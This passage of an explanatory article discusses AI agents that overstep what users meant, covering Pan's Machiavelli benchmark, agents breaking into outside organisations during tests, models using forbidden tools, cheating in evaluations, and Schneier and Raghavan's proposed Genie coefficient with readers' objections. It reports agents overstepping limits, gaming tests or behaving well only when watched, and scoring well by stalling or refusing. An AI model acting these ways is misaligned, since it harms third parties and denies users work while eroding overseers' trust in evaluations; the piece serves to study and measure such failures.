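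Pan also measured what agents do when harmful behaviour is rewarded. His Machiavelli benchmark consists of text-based adventure games with 572,322 scenes labelled for, among other things, who gets hurt and whether the player has acted unethically. Agents trained to maximise their reward behaved less morally than agents that picked actions at random. Simple measures helped. In one game, an agent recognised that killing a character would earn it an achievement, but chose not to because its prompt included an instruction to behave ethically. The agents at OpenAI had explicit limits too, so a prompt that works in a game may not be enough when an agent is stuck.

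Schneier and Raghavan cite research in which AI models under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. They also report, in their July essay on the attack, that the UK's AI Security Institute has started tracking cheating in evaluations of leading models.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to an article in The Register, quoted by a reader of Schneier and Raghavan, it found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation. That is about one in 47,000 runs, far below the rate in OpenAI's test. The comparison is weak evidence of which company's models behave better, because OpenAI's figure comes from a single test with many impossible tasks, a very persistent model and a message board. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, so its total would leave out lesser breaches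 of a task's limits.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers. Companies would also need to publish how many runs they had checked so that readers could calculate how often incidents occur.

### The Genie coefficient

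Schneier and Raghavan propose to measure this behaviour with a Genie coefficient, which would express the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what the AI did. The name comes from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. They distinguish two kinds of failure and name them after figures from folklore. An AI that reads requests too literally is a Dionysus genie, after the god who granted Midas his wish. If someone asks it to deal with spam calls, it might change their phone number. An AI that does damage on the way to the right result is a golem genie. If someone asks it for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd other people out of the queue.

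Ordinary mistakes don't count, such as supplying the second quarter's figures when the user wanted the third's, and neither does obeying malicious instructions that a stranger has planted. Schneier and Raghavan judge an agent by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, and they accept that this requires human judgement. They would score a model together with its harness, because the harness affects how freely the model can act.

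Each task in the benchmark would include a tempting choice that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks would have no honest solution. The same request could appear in several contexts that call for different responses. "Help!" might come from someone with a broken hip, someone on a sliding ladder or a passenger in a train crash. An agent that always sent one ambulance would fail two of the three.

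Schneier and Raghavan would score the two kinds of failure both separately and together, weighting each failure by the harm it would cause. They give no formula, but an invented example shows the effect of weighting. Suppose that over 1,000 tasks one agent makes 20 mistakes that each cause 1 unit of harm, while another makes a single mistake that causes 500. The second agent scores better if mistakes are only counted, but worse if they are weighted by harm.

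They would also judge agents by their worst behaviour instead of their best. For this to be fair, every agent needs the same number of runs. An agent that goes badly wrong in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 runs, and a 99% chance in 500. Very rare failures may not show up unless the tasks make them more likely. At the rate Anthropic found, 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including a break-in.

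The scoring must also avoid rewarding refusal. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a model could earn a perfect score by stalling, refusing, or asking so many clarifying questions that it never did the job, so they say nobody should measure genie behaviour in isolation. In the invented example, an agent that refused all 1,000 tasks would cause no harm and beat both other agents. Reporting the number of completed tasks alongside the harm would expose this, but combining them in one score would require deciding how much harm a completed task is worth. Refusing an urgent request can also cause harm, so failing to send a needed ambulance should count against an agent just as sending forty unnecessary ones does.

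In September 2026, Schneier and Raghavan still described the coefficient as something they had recently proposed, and gave no scores for any system.

### Objections to the coefficient

Several readers objected in the comments on the original essay. Clive Robinson argued that a permissive test with real tools and some impossible tasks was almost exactly what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Schneier and Raghavan had asked for a safe, isolated copy of a real system, but OpenAI had also meant its test to be isolated. Testers could reduce the danger by using tasks that need no hacking skills, such as booking tickets on an imitation website.

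Another reader warned that AI systems can, or soon will, recognise when someone is testing them. The Hugging Face attack makes this a serious concern, because the agents spent days reasoning about how they would be scored. An agent that behaved well only when it suspected it was being scored could get an excellent Genie coefficient.

Schneier and Raghavan also see a use for the coefficient in law. They suggest that users should be responsible for the plain intent of what they ask, and that if an AI violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's. Chris Heinz, another reader, replied that people who choose an unreliable tool are responsible for the results, just as a construction company is responsible for a bridge it builds with substandard steel. Published scores might strengthen his argument, since a user who chose an agent with a bad score would have known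 the risk.

EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes the claim that benchmarks of intent are scarce, arguing that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge earlier benchmarks for cheating by coding agents and unpredictable behaviour by customer-support agents, but argue that nothing yet ties this work together. Their further claim in July, that nothing scores whether a system does what its user meant, is too strong. The block-building game with Literal Lisa and the tests of CLIPS both scored this, although neither gave the system a chance to do damage along the way.

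The newsletter's author also finds the framing incomplete, because an agent needs both a vague request and excessive power before it can do something outrageous. Fable could open browsers and build tools only because its setup allowed it to. The author would have told it to leave the dependencies alone, find the cause and propose the smallest reasonable fix, and would then have approved the change. The author wants precise requests, models that fill in what the requests leave out, people who watch the agent work, and systems that restrict what it can do. The author says Schneier and Raghavan rely on only the first two, which is a little unfair, since they also propose running the same model in different harnesses to find out which limits keep it under control.

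The author would instead measure how often an agent takes on consequential new authority without asking for approval. Taking authority without approval describes the attack on Hugging Face better than a gap in understanding does, because the agents had recognised the limit before they crossed it. The author concedes that harmless decisions are hard to separate from consequential ones, and separating them requires much the same judgement as the reasonable-person standard. The booking system evidently accepted the gym assistant's cancellation of a stranger's reservation, so a benchmark that defined the assistant's authority by what the software permitted would have recorded nothing wrong.
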